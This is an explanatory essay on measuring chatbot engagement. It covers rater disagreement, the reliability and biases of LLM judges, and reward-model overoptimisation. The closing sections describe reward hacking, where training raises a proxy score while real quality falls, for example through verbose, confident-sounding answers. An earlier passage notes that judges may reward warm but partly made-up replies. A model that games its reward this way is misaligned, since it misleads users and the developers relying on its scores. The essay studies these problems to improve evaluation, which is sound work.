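Ji and colleagues showed that live ratings could work with better quality control. Each crowd worker talked to six chatbots in random order, sending at least ten messages to each. Five were genuine, and the sixth replied with random lines from other conversations, with some words replaced to distort their meaning. After each chat, the worker rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with seven statements, including that the conversation was interesting and that it was fun.

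The researchers kept a worker's ratings only if the worker had scored the nonsense chatbot significantly lower than the genuine ones. In the first round, 76 of 249 workers failed this test. The test didn't require workers to agree with one another, so someone with unusual tastes could pass as long as she disliked nonsense. To correct for harsh and lenient workers, the researchers then converted each rating $x$ to

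$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of that worker's ratings. A 70 from someone who usually gives 80 therefore counts as below average. Finally, they averaged these scores for each of ten chatbots.

They repeated the whole procedure, and the ten chatbots' overall scores in the two rounds correlated at 0.969, their interest scores at 0.952 and their fun scores at 0.927. This was a real improvement on discarding the ratings. But the 0.969 compares averages, each covering about 95 conversations per round, so it doesn't measure how well two people agree. By the formula for the reliability of averages, the score from a single conversation would need a reliability of only about 0.25 to produce that correlation, slightly less than Müller and colleagues found for one reader's rating of satisfaction.

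The ten chatbots also differed widely in quality, which made them easier to rank than two versions of the same model would be. Even so, when Ji and colleagues tested which chatbots were significantly better than others, 18% of the conclusions differed between the rounds.

Among pairs of workers who rated the same chatbots and passed the quality check, the most common correlations between their ratings were between 0.6 and 0.7. Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with which chatbot was better. All ten chatbots scored higher for fluency than for not seeming robotic, so two workers' ratings could correlate just because both workers noticed that difference.

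Two people who chat with the same chatbot can rate it differently without either being wrong. Ji and colleagues let workers choose their topics, and only 5% of the conversations involved two workers who had chosen the same one. One person may have enjoyed talking about dogs while another was bored by the chatbot's views on football.

### Choosing between two replies

Comparing two replies to the same message removes this source of disagreement. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists earlier figures for how often people agreed, including 81% in MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 66% in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' replies. If people picked between two replies at random, with no ties allowed, they would agree 50% of the time.

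Meta's annotators make such comparisons in two ways. In static annotation, they read a finished conversation and judge the last reply. In interactive annotation, they talk to an AI character themselves and judge its replies after each turn. Nie and colleagues tested how much disagreement between annotators matters when their choices are used to train a reward model. Three annotators independently chose the more engaging of two replies in conversations from real users, and the researchers trained reward models on different selections of the labels.

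The table shows how often a pointwise reward model, which scores each reply separately, picked the same reply as the annotators.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy against one random annotator | Accuracy against unanimous choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous choices only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

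Measured against one annotator's choices, training barely helped. Measured against unanimous choices, it raised accuracy by about four points.

A simple example explains most of this difference. Suppose that one third of the pairs have a clear winner that every annotator sees, and that the annotators effectively toss a coin for the rest. Three coin tosses match a quarter of the time, so the annotators would be unanimous on

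$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

of the pairs. A model that always picked the clear winners would get only 67% against single labels and 83% against unanimous ones. If training improved the model by six points on the clear pairs, its accuracy would rise by two points against single labels and four against unanimous ones. The actual rise against single labels was at most 1.2 points, so the example doesn't fit perfectly, but it shows how noise can hide an improvement.

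The choice of training labels made little difference. Nie and colleagues conclude that a model can learn from noisy labels because the general pattern shows through. A developer who can afford 30,000 judgments of engagement may therefore do better to have annotators label 30,000 different pairs once than 10,000 pairs three times, while keeping a smaller set with several labels per pair for testing. (Nie and colleagues caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.)

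Meta collected interactive choices in batches over several months. Its reward models, when trained on earlier batches, predicted later choices with 50–55% accuracy, close to chance, compared with 56–62% for static choices. When the training data included the batch being predicted, accuracy on interactive choices rose to 61–67%.

The models must have learned something that applied to one batch but not the next, because random noise alone would have been impossible to predict. Perhaps they learned the tastes of the annotators working that month, the topics those annotators chose or the habits of the chatbots that wrote the replies. Nie and colleagues suggest that interactive conversations change more between batches or are harder to judge. Whatever the cause, a model that had learned a general idea of what people find engaging should have done better than chance on the next batch.

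### When a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

Human agreement was even lower in Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*. One language model played a user with a given personality, such as neurotic or extraverted, and another played an assistant that booked hotels and restaurants. For each of 175 pairs of these conversations, two people recruited on Prolific judged which assistant the user would find more satisfying, or whether the two were about the same. Two LLM judges did the same task.

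| | Two people | A person and an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 47.4% (kappa 0.19) | 59.0% (kappa 0.34) |
| Without ties | 65.1% (kappa 0.30) | 76.3% (kappa 0.53) |

The LLM judges agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. Ties explain part of the disagreement in the first row, because people called a tie in 22% of their ratings and the judges in 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. But even when the researchers left ties out, the judges still agreed with people more than people did with each other.

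This sounds paradoxical, but it happens whenever people are noisy and the judge is consistent. Suppose that each pair has a shared favourite, which each person picks 77.5% of the time. Two people then agree when both pick it or both miss it, which happens in

$$0.775^2 + 0.225^2 \approx 65\%$$

of cases. A judge that always picks the favourite agrees with each person 77.5% of the time. These figures are very close to the observed 65.1% and 76.3%, so the results are what one would expect if the judges nearly always picked what the readers tended to prefer.

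Shoaeinaeini and colleagues take their result as support for the judges' reliability. It is good evidence that the judges can stand in for readers, but not that they are better than readers at identifying what satisfies a user. The study had no real users, and the researchers describe the ratings as an observer's view of presumed satisfaction. The readers and the judges also worked from the same criteria, such as tone and helpfulness, so they could easily have made the same mistakes.

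One such mistake is plausible here, because the judges preferred assistants that adapted to the user's personality but gave them slightly lower scores for truthfulness. A reader might find a warm, reassuring description of a restaurant very satisfying, but a diner who went there would be less pleased to find that the assistant had made part of it up.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beyond correlation* that noisy human labels can make even a useless judge look good. If two people disagree about an item, a third label will agree with them at least as well as they agree with each other, even if it is random. Elangovan and colleagues recommend separately examining the items on which people agree.

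In one of their tests, five people labelled whether one sentence followed from another. Across all items, the people agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha 0.70) about as much as their majority choice agreed with an LLM judge's (0.72). On the items where all five people agreed, alpha was 1.00 among the people and 0.83 between their choice and the judge's. Part of this gap arises because the researchers selected these items for human agreement. The judge's disagreement with all five people on 11% of the items is more telling, because it is unlikely to come from noise in the human labels.

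The same check on the hotel and restaurant conversations is fairly reassuring. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues report that both people agreed against a judge in only 7 or 8 of the 175 pairs, or under 5%. However, the two people agreed with each other on only 83 pairs, and the judge contradicted them in closer to 10% of those.

Human disagreement can also make an LLM judge look worse than it is. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated models' legal reasoning on scales from 1 to 5. Their scores were within one point of each other 87–91% of the time, but alpha for comprehensiveness was only 0.09. Three LLM judges agreed with each other much more (0.41), but correlated with the people's average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges were following a pattern of their own rather than human judgment. That may be right, but if one person's rating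 has a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge's expected correlation with that average is only √0.23 ≈ 0.48.

### Noise or taste

Most of these calculations treat disagreement as noise. On this view, each reply has a true level of engagement, and raters misjudge it because they are tired, careless or unsure how to use the scale, so averaging more people's ratings brings the score closer to that level.

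Raters may instead disagree because they want different things. One user might like a chatbot that asks about her plants, while another finds it nosy. Adding raters would then make the average more precise, but the average might not match anyone's opinion. If half the users would give a chatbot 5 for engagement and the other half would give it 1, its average would be 3, which wrongly suggests that everyone finds it mediocre.

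A single rater can also think that more than one answer is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when raters have to choose anyway. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, separate three sources of variation in ratings: real differences in how people interpret the question, mistakes, and the effect of forcing a choice. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, they express this as

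$$O = F(E\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of raters who would accept each set of answers after careful thought, $E$ adds their mistakes, $F$ describes how they choose when they accept more than one answer, and $O$ is the result the researcher sees.

Suppose that 30% of raters think the basil reply is clearly engaging, 20% think it clearly isn't and 50% think either answer is reasonable. If nobody makes a mistake and the undecided raters say yes with probability $f$, the share of yes answers is $0.30 + 0.50f$.

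With $f = 0.6$, 60% of raters say yes. With $f = 0.2$, 40% do, so the majority verdict changes from "engaging" to "not engaging" although nobody's opinion of the reply has changed. An LLM judge that shares the raters' opinions but answers differently when undecided would look wrong.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. In this example, 80% would accept "yes" and 70% would accept "no", so many raters would accept both. In the earlier version of their paper, they tested five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after accounting for raters being forced to pick one answer. The test didn't cover engagement, but raters have at least as much room to interpret "engaging" as "toxic".

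The two views of disagreement have different implications for keeping only unanimous items. If disagreement is noise, unanimous labels are cleaner, but some still reflect chance agreement, as a third of the unanimous pairs did in the coin-toss example.

If raters disagree because their tastes differ, keeping only unanimous items distorts the data. Suppose 60% of people prefer a playful reply and 40% a plain one. Three random annotators will all agree in only 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28% of such cases, so a developer who keeps only unanimous items discards most of them. The playful reply wins 0.216/0.28 ≈ 77% of the cases that remain, although only 60% of people prefer it. Annotators usually agree when one reply is obviously broken, so most of those pairs are kept, and the remaining data is more informative about avoiding faults than about what different people enjoy.

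Testing only on unanimous items also raises any model's score. Before any of the new training, the reward model in Meta's experiment scored 59.0% against single labels and 66.8% against unanimous ones. A developer who reports only the score against unanimous labels should also say how many pairs the annotators disagreed on.

Random choices and evenly split preferences produce the same labels, so a developer can't distinguish noise from differences in taste when each rater judges each pair only once. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later would help. Raters who often reverse their choices are adding noise, which more ratings will help to average out. If raters stick to their choices and still disagree with each other, their tastes differ, and the developer could report how users divide instead of a single score.

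## Do LLM judges rate the same qualities that people do?

An LLM judge can come close to people's average rating without rating the same quality. Readers may score the basil reply highly because the question about the drainage hole shows attention to the plant. A judge may give the same score because the reply is friendly, tidy and ends with a question. Readers and the judge would then disagree about a friendly, tidy reply that ended with a pointless question.

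### How a developer sets up a judge

Researchers have used language models as judges since at least 2023, when G-Eval used OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate generated text, including how engaging a chatbot's replies were. Any part of the prompt that a developer writes for the judge can affect the score.

The question put to an LLM judge can be very short. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) gave two LLM judges a description of the character a chatbot was playing, the conversation so far and three possible replies. The judges rated each reply from 1 to 5 for "overall response quality" and ranked the three. In one example, the character is a partly deaf museum guide whose conversation partner has just mentioned having a strict mother. One reply offers sympathy, another mentions the character's job and a third asks what the partner does for a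 living. The prompt doesn't specify whether sympathy, staying in character or asking questions matters most, so the judge has to decide.

*EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, more guidance. The model rated Japanese conversations between patients with chronic illnesses and supporters on seven five-point scales, each with a definition. General empathy covers how warmly the supporter acknowledges the patient's feelings, and emotion-specific empathy covers how accurately the supporter identifies the emotion. If a patient was disappointed, a warm reply about how frightened they must be would score well on the first scale but badly on the second.

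The script around the judge also affects the score. She and colleagues automatically gave a dialogue the lowest rating if the model did not write it in the required format. Suppose a model's correctly formatted dialogues average 4.5 for empathy, but one in ten of its dialogues has the wrong format and gets a 1. Its overall average falls to 4.15, below that of a slightly less empathetic model that always scores 4.2 with no formatting mistakes. To catch similar problems with the judge's output, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends recording whether the script could read each verdict and what it did if it couldn't.

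Developers often average several scores. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rated how well 49 models gave emotional support. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored every conversation twice, and for a subset the researchers took the median score of five judges from different model families. They estimated the noise between repeated runs of one judge at 0.095 and the noise between judges at 1.439, about 15 times as much. Averaging repeated scores from one judge therefore makes the result steadier but does almost nothing to reduce the differences between judges given the same instructions.

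### Where judges match people

Zhang and Traum found that LLM judges and people gave similar ratings, even though the prompt was brief. Two people and two LLM judges (OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1) rated three replies in each of 20 conversations. One reply came from the person in the original conversation, one from a basic chatbot and one from a chatbot that also looked up stories related to its character.

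| Source of the reply | Average rating from people | Average rating from LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.85 | 4.08 |
| Basic chatbot | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Chatbot with stories | 2.45 | 2.40 |

All four raters put the three sources in the same order. Within each source, the two people's ratings correlated at 0.44 on average, a person's and an LLM judge's at 0.43, and the two judges' at 0.50. Correcting for noise raises the correlation between people and judges to about 0.9 (0.43/√(0.44 × 0.50)), so the judges seem to have picked up nearly everything that the two people's ratings had in common. Older automatic measures, which count the words a reply shares with the original human reply, correlated with the same ratings at only −0.01 to 0.19 on average.

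Zhang and Traum call the human and LLM judgments statistically indistinguishable, but 20 conversations are too few to rule out large differences. With 20 replies, a measured correlation of 0.44 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.74. DeepSeek-R1's ratings correlated at 0.73 with one person's for the chatbot with stories, and at 0.07 with the other person's for the basic chatbot. One of the two people was an author of the paper. Because the people and the LLMs all rated overall quality, the results don't show whether they would agree about engagement or warmth.

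Other researchers have found good agreement in health care. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews ten studies that compared LLM judges with human experts and reports a median kappa of 0.78. But agreement can vary widely between criteria even when it is good overall. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three LLM judges rated chatbots' replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their majority verdict agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.74, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.97 for "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes".

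A rater can easily see whether a reply refers the user to help, but has to interpret the reply to decide whether it embellishes. Rating warmth, curiosity or engagement is probably more like judging embellishment. Adding a few easily checked criteria to a rubric can raise the judge's overall agreement with people without making it any better at rating these qualities.

### Ties and the order of the replies

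In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers, including leading models of April 2026. On MT-Bench, where human experts had compared pairs of answers to open-ended questions, the judges picked the answer that the expert preferred in 79–85% of cases, about as often as people agree with each other there. But kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51, 34 to 41 points lower than the raw agreement.

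Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. With three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie), they put that at about one third. But this explains only a small part of it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with people in 84.9% of cases, correcting for chance would give

$$\kappa = \frac{0.849 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} \approx 0.77$$

The reported kappa is 0.51. Most of the remaining gap between kappa and the 84.9% agreement rate probably comes from ties, because the agreement rate leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement is one third, this kappa means the judge matched people on about 67% of all pairs.

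The judges therefore seem much better at picking the reply people prefer than at recognising when people have no preference. The judges in Shoaeinaeini and colleagues' study also called far fewer ties than people did. Ordinary models often write replies that are about equally engaging, so a judge that rarely calls a tie will report a preference for many pairs that people would call ties.

A judge's choice can also depend on which reply comes first in the prompt. Norman and colleagues had judges compare the same pairs of replies several times, in both orders. The table shows how consistent each of five judges was across repeated comparisons (Krippendorff's alpha) and how often the verdict changed when the order was reversed.

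| Judge | Agreement with its own repeated verdicts | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% |

When the order of the replies stayed the same, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the 17 judges that took this test, but it changed its verdict on nearly one pair in five when the order was switched. A judge that always chose the first reply would be perfectly consistent until the order changed. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often as Qwen, but it was less consistent when the order stayed the same and had little overall preference for either position, so more of its changes were probably noise.

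Norman and colleagues also measure position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the reply in one position. Their figure for Qwen 3 8B is 19.2 points, which is hard to reconcile with the table. If only 18.9% of verdicts depend on the order of the replies, the first reply can win at most 59.5% of comparisons, a bias of 9.5 points. Ties or a difference between the two tests may explain the discrepancy, so the share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret.

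A developer can reduce position bias by showing the judge every pair in both orders and counting a win only when the two verdicts match. Neither reply then benefits from its position, but this method requires twice as many judgments and gives no winner when the verdicts differ.

KR-20, another common reliability statistic, may describe the replies more than the judge. It measures how far the answers to different questions go together. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a set of yes-or-no questions about each reply. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its answers and almost the same, 0.5231, for answers with no scoring errors, so the low value does not show that the judge was unreliable.

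### Length and leniency

Length seems to affect recent judges less than it did earlier ones, at least when they compare pairs of answers. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that, for all of them, the correlation between the judge's choice and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. However, they tested only one prompt and caution against assuming that judges ignore length under other instructions. In Contreras's study, judges scored replies for verbosity one at a time, and their scores closely followed the word count.

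People's own choices may also reflect length and formatting. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple models to predict which of two replies people had preferred on MT-Bench. The models used only surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters, and one was right for 67.4% of pairs. Judges that agree with people on 79–85% of pairs clearly do better than this, but by a much smaller margin than they beat a coin toss. If people favour longer answers for no good reason, a judge that ignores length will agree with them less often, even though it is the better judge.

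Leniency, a tendency to give high scores to everything, can change how models rank because scores cannot go above the top of the scale. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, 60% of one chatbot's replies deserve a 5 and 40% deserve a 3, while all of another's deserve a 4. The first chatbot should rank higher, with an average of 4.2 against 4.0. A lenient judge that adds a point wherever it can would leave the first chatbot's 5s unchanged and raise its 3s to 4, for an average of 4.6. It would raise all of the second chatbot's scores to 5, which puts the second chatbot ahead.

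### Whether more capable judges are closer to people

More capable models don't necessarily make better judges of what people like. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, kappa rose from 0.31 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, which uses people's preferences, the same models' kappas were 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46.

Disagreement between people could explain much of this, because it left the newer models little room to improve. Either way, a developer can't choose a judge of engagement by its success on factual questions. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench ranking is not very informative either, since the kappas of adjacent judges differ by only 0.6 points on average.

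### Whether the verdict changes when the quality does

Swapping the order of two replies tests whether a judge keeps its verdict when nothing important has changed. A judge that gives every reply a 4 would pass this test. Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge must also change its verdict when a small edit alters the quality it is supposed to measure.

One study tested seven judges on overclaiming, which means stating more in a scientific sentence than the evidence supports. For example, "The method may improve performance in this basin" becomes an overclaim if an editor changes "this basin" to "all basins", or "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". Other edits, such as making the wording more formal, do not change the claim.

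If $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on a sentence $x$ and $T(x)$ is the edited sentence, the two scores are

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(T(x))] \quad \text{for edits that keep the claim the same}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(T(x))] \quad \text{for edits that change it}$$

A language model wrote the edits, a second model checked them, and three human annotators independently decided whether each edit made the sentence claim more. The annotators agreed in 85% of cases. The researchers kept the edits that most annotators read as intended, which left 246 that changed the claim and 96 that didn't. They dropped two kinds of edit that were meant to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim, because the annotators couldn't agree about them, so $S$ doesn't test whether judges ignore extra length.

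The judges graded each sentence, and the researchers used a cut-off to turn the grades into verdicts. They set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. The table shows how often the verdict changed, averaged over the seven judges.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes | 44.5% |
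| Extend the claim to a related field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Drop a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general rule | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge ("may") | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Use more formal wording | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

Weighted by the number of edits in each row, the verdict changed in 31.9% of the cases where it should have and 5.5% of those where it shouldn't have. So $R$ is 0.319 and $S$ is 1 − 0.055 = 0.945.

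The contrast between 0.945 and 0.319 makes the judges look worse than they were, because the researchers chose cut-offs that kept $S$ above 0.90. A more sensitive cut-off would have raised $R$ but lowered $S$. The judges also changed their verdicts nearly six times as often for real changes as for harmless ones, so they did respond to the claim. But at an acceptable rate of false alarms, they missed about two thirds of the changes that people saw.

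People had an easier task, though, because they saw both versions side by side, while the judges apparently graded one sentence at a time. Some of the overclaims counted as missed may also have lowered a judge's grade slightly, but not enough to cross the cut-off.

Consistency was again a poor guide to how well a judge detected real changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected the most, 56%, but gave the same grade to a repeated sentence only 41% of the time. Llama 4 Scout repeated its grade 97% of the time but detected only 9% of the changes. All seven judges were relatively small or inexpensive models, so leading models may do better.

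In principle, the same test would work for curiosity. Swapping two sentences of the advice about the basil should not change the curiosity score, but replacing the question about the drainage hole with "Would you like me to continue?" should lower it. For engagement, it would be hard to find edits whose effect people agree on. Chen and colleagues had a clear standard, which was whether a sentence goes beyond its evidence, but one reader may enjoy a joke about dead houseplants that another finds annoying.

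### Judges validated by other judges

When people disagree this much, researchers may be tempted to check an LLM judge against other LLM judges. Huang and colleagues did this for emotional support, where they put the correlation between human raters at about 0.45. Their five judges correlated at 0.47 to 0.63 individually and at about 0.84 when pooled, which they describe as at or above the level of agreement between people.

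That comparison favours the judges, because it sets a pooled score against individual people. By the formula for the reliability of averages, five judges with an individual reliability of 0.51 would reach 0.84 when pooled. If 0.45 is the correlation between two individual people, the average of five people would have a reliability of

$$\frac{5 \times 0.45}{1 + 4 \times 0.45} \approx 0.80$$

The judges' advantage almost disappears when both sides get the same number of raters.

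Agreement between judges from different companies makes it unlikely that a score is random noise or a quirk of one model, but it doesn't rule out an error that all the judges share, such as the one Contreras suspected in judges' ratings of responsiveness. Adding judges doesn't always improve the match with people. In the psychosis study, the majority verdict of three judges agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.75 for Gemini alone.

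Researchers can also get judges to agree more by changing what the judges rate. When Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric so that the judges had to count things, the spread between strong judges' scores fell by 85%. If a developer replaced "How warm is this reply?" with "How many of the user's feelings does this reply name?", judges would probably agree on the count, but a chatbot could score highly by listing feelings coldly.

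The same study has one comparison with people, and the evidence is weak. It uses ESConv, a collection of support conversations between people in which the supporters rated their own relevance from 1 to 5. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with these ratings. But the supporters' ratings bunched at the top of the scale, and the researchers calculated 0.40 with a shortcut that assumes no ties:

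$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a conversation's two ranks and $n$ is the number of conversations. Suppose every supporter gave the same rating, so that the ratings carried no information, while the judges' scores all differed. If tied ratings share their average rank, as is usual, $\sum d^2$ is $n(n^2-1)/12$ and the formula gives 0.5. A result of 0.40 could therefore come almost entirely from ties. Huang and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, which handles ties properly, and it was only 0.15. Tau is usually lower than a rank correlation, but 0.40 would normally correspond to a tau of about 0.27.

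The supporters' ratings of themselves are a poor standard because nearly all of them gave themselves top marks, so such a low figure doesn't show that the judges were wrong. More persuasive evidence comes from changing the models' behaviour and checking whether the judges' scores change too. On a ten-point scale for advice restraint, which means knowing when not to give advice, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1, although its average over all nine scales was only 0.32 lower. When the researchers told GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points. Restraint scores also tended to be lower when replies offered more solutions, although the correlation was modest (−0.34).

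These results suggest that the judges respond to restraint, much as Chen and colleagues' second test requires. But a direct instruction to stop giving advice changes the replies a lot, and a large change, like the exaggerated traits that Feng and colleagues tested, is easier to detect than an ordinary difference. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not replace a study in which people use the same rubric. Such a study could also test whether people in distress feel better supported by the restrained replies, since someone who wanted practical help might reasonably rate them low.

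## What happens to a rating when a model is trained to raise it?

Developers also use ratings to decide which replies a model should learn to give. Suppose a chatbot writes 16 replies to the user with the limp basil, a judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one as a training example. That reply is probably better than average, but the judge probably also scored it too high, because a reply is more likely to come first if the judge overrates it.

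### Picking the best of 16 replies

A simple model shows how much of the winner's lead is real. Let each reply's score be its true quality plus the judge's error,

$$S = Q + E$$

where $Q$ and $E$ are independent, normally distributed and have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean (an approximation by Chen and Tyler (1999) gives 1.76). The winning reply's score is therefore about 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50 points above average.

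Its expected quality, given its score, is

$$E[Q \mid S] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}\,S = \frac{1}{2}\,S$$

so quality is only 1.25 points above average. The other 1.25 points are error.

Now suppose a second judge scores the winning reply. This judge is as accurate as the first, and its errors correlate with the first judge's at ρ. The covariance between the two judges' scores is 1 + ρ, so the second judge is expected to report a gain of

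$$\frac{1+\rho}{2} \times 2.50 = 1.25\,(1+\rho)$$

| Correlation between the judges' errors (ρ) | Correlation between their scores for ordinary replies | Gain the second judge reports | Real gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 (the same judge) | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

The second column shows a problem with choosing a second judge by how well it agrees with the first. In this model, a judge that agrees at 0.90 overstates the gain by 80%, while one that agrees at 0.50 reports it correctly. Real judges also differ in accuracy, so low agreement can just mean that the second judge is inaccurate.

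"Error" here means everything in the score except quality, including consistent biases, such as always adding half a point when a reply ends with a question. The real share of the gain equals the squared correlation between score and quality (0.5 in this example), which can be much lower than the judge's reliability.

The calculation assumes that quality and error are independent, which might not be true, for example if the judge makes bigger mistakes on unusual replies. It also assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, and they might not. If the variance of quality were twice that of the error, two thirds of the gain would be real instead of half.

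In this model, expected quality is always half the score, so choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set always raises expected quality. With 4 replies to choose from, the score rises by 1.46 and quality by 0.73. With 1,000 replies, the score rises by about 4.6 and quality by about 2.3. A developer in this situation would overestimate the gain from training but would still be right to train.

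Quality falls only if some of the very highest-scoring replies are bad. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is gibberish that gets the top score. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 replies, there is a 1.6% chance that it is gibberish. With 5,000 replies, the chance is over 99%.

### When the score rises and quality falls

*Overoptimisation* is when a score keeps rising after quality has peaked. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes this as a recurring pattern in training runs, with the reward climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. Its example is verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

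The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to rate replies at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the OpenAI researchers used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of replies. They then used the smaller models' scores either to pick the best of $n$ replies or to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

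At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score's path with two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different replies have moved from those of the original chatbot. When the best of $n$ replies is selected, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.84 for 16 replies. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ describes the effect that lowers it as $d$ grows.

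The first formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the replies are no better than those the developer started with. Under the second formula, the chatbot loses all its gains at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

They expect the fall to come mostly from replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. The chatbot then learns to write answers far longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

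The reward model becomes less reliable as the chatbot changes, so a developer can pause training often to train a new reward model on fresh replies. If the chatbot covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, the second formula predicts a final gold score that is higher by $\beta d \log k$. Gao and colleagues derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. Retraining also leaves the ordinary selection effect in place, because each new reward model will make mistakes too.

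These experiments used small GPT-3 models as chatbots and are now mainly of historical interest, but later work has found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The same type of curve fitted the chatbots' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. A correction for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

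Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much the amount of preference data matters. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Their theory treats a chatbot's possible replies as draws from a normal distribution, much like the example with 16 replies, and gives an upper limit on the gain in quality:

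$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality between replies, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible replies that suit a given message. Once $K$ passes the second term, moving the chatbot further from its starting point cannot raise the limit. Only more data can, and it does so slowly. In the experiments, the highest gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% when $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000. (A curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well.)

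Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to find each peak. A developer who has only the reward model's score can't identify the peak, because that score looks equally good before and after it.

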